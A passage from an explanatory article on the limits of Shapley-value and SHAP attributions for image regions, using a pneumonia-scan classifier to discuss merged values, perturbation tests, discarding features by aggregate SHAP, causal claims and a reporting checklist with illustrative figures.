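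The proof works only if the background averages 0, which the proposition doesn't state. With a single baseline of 0.8, which meets the stated condition, the signs differ only about 2% of the time for n = 2. How often attributions mislead therefore depends heavily on the background.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of them image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether attributions predicted the direction of the response or whether it would be unusually strong. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image results are weak evidence about regions, because the test changed single pixels while the SHAP software blanked out groups of them.

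### Merged values and direct tests

Using whole regions as players doesn't avoid the theorem. Merged values are complete, because they add up to the total. They are also linear in the corresponding sense. If the score is a sum of separate functions g of the regions, adding region R changes v by the same amount in every coalition:

merged value of R = g_R(its content in the image) − average of g_R over the background

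Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a version for groups of features, in which the rival networks are sums of single-pixel functions. Such networks have no joint effects, so a region's merged value equals its pooled value. They show that this value can be set to any number without changing the network's behaviour near the image. A sum of piecewise linear functions of single pixels needs only a few ReLU units per pixel, although their richness condition for a group allows a number of linear pieces that doubles with every pixel.

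The proof covers marginal replacement, including a single baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional replacement but leave it to future work.

A regional share can predict the model's response to only one change, which is replacing the region with background data. If the regions have no joint effects, this replacement lowers the score by exactly the region's merged value, averaged over the background. Otherwise, the removal test is needed to measure the drop.

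One run is enough to learn whether healthy lungs would have lowered this patient's score. Checking a whole range of changes takes more. Suppose the score moves by at most L for each unit of change in a feature, and the analyst wants to detect a shift of at least ε somewhere within a range of width δ. Bilodeau and colleagues give the chance of finding it with n random changes as

1 − (1 − 2ε / (L × δ))ⁿ

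With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, 20 runs detect the shift 99% of the time. The factor of 2 accounts for both sides of the peak, so if the largest shift is at the end of the range, the detection rate is 88%. The test never gives a false positive, because a network that doesn't respond to the feature shows no shift.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. In one calculation, about 20,000 runs give a detection rate above 90% for ten pixels of a watermark. Nobody can search every possible change to a region of 9,000 pixels this way, so direct tests can show that a network responds to particular changes, but they can't rule out a response to untested ones.

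### "The region can be ignored"

Researchers often average a feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and drop the feature if the average is small. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival comparison.

Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, prove that discarding a feature because its aggregate SHAP value is small is unsafe. A feature's SHAP value can be 0 on every real input even though the function clearly depends on it. This happens when the feature's effects on combinations of feature values that never occur in the data cancel its effects on real ones.

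A region can get a 0% share even when the score on real images depends only on that region. For example, an image might have three patches, p, q and r, each either 0 or 1, with q and r equal in every real image. The score is p when q and r match and −5p when they don't, so it equals p on every real image. The four kinds of real image are equally common and serve as the background. For an image with p = 1, patch p changes the average score by 0.5 if it is added first, −1 if second and 0.5 if last. These changes average 0. For p = 0 the signs reverse and the average is still 0. Patch p therefore gets 0% of the prediction for every real image, and q and r get 50% each.

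Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values, so that every combination of feature values can occur. They prove that a feature is safe to drop if its average absolute SHAP value is small on the shuffled data. A version of this result for KernelSHAP holds even when KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley values poorly. In the example, shuffling raises p's average absolute SHAP value from 0 to 1, correctly showing that p should not be dropped.

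For photographs, shuffling every pixel separately would produce something close to noise. Treating regions as the players and shuffling whole regions between aligned scans is more practical. Merging q and r into one region also helps, because it removes the impossible combinations and gives p the whole total of 0.5.

The theorem concerns values that are small in units of the score when averaged over many inputs. A region with a 2% share of one prediction may have a large share of the next, and 2% of a large total can still change the decision.

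### "The region matters in the world"

Sarpong and Commey list several statements from applied papers that attributions cannot support on their own, including that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". Replacing the lung region of a scan shows what causes the network's score to change, but it does not change the patient's illness. A network that relies on the hospital's label in the image can predict pneumonia correctly without having learned anything about the disease.

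Bruintjes and van Gemert show that a network can use information that does not help with its task. They treated a vision transformer's position embedding as a player and calculated its share of the combined value of position and image. On photographs of house numbers, where the task is to read the middle digit, position had a high share, and networks trained without position information were much less accurate. On satellite images, where position carries no information about the label, its share was lower but still above zero, and networks were more accurate without it.

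Training a new network without a region tests whether the region's information is useful for the task. A share from one trained network can't test this. Even a useful region need not reflect a cause of the disease. For example, a hospital's label may improve accuracy because that hospital takes the severe cases. A causal claim about the disease needs a separate model of how the data arose, and usually evidence from outside the network.

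### What to report with a share

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use attributions. It covers the model and score, the features and their grouping, the reference, the value function, the sampling, the mathematical properties, the approximation error, sanity checks, a faithfulness or stability measure, and the known weaknesses that apply. It also covers whether signed values were kept, dropped, clipped or smoothed before display. It has no separate entry for merged values, and a regional share needs one. The table adapts the checklist to regions, with invented figures for the pneumonia scan.

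| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Output score | The pneumonia logit is 4.1 for this scan and −0.9 on average for the references, so the total is 5.0. |
| Players | 196 square patches, each assigned to the lungs, the heart, the hospital's label or everything else before the calculation. |
| Replacement | Patches from 100 healthy scans from the same hospital, drawn without regard to what is still visible. |
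| Estimator and error | 1,000 random orders, each paired with its reverse. The 95% interval for the lungs' pooled share is 65% to 71%. |
| Pooling formula | Signed sum. The lungs have +4.0 and −0.6, which makes 3.4, or 68%. |
| Merged value | 3.1, or 62%, from all 16 coalitions of the four regions. With a blurred copy as the replacement, it is 57%. |
| Test result | Healthy lungs lower the score by 3.6, and the lungs alone raise it by 2.4. Random areas of the same size lower it by 1.2 on average. |

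These figures support the claim that, when the scan is divided into these four regions, the lungs account for 62% of the difference between its pneumonia logit and that of healthy scans from the same hospital. The removal test also supports the claim that healthy lungs would have lowered the score by 3.6.
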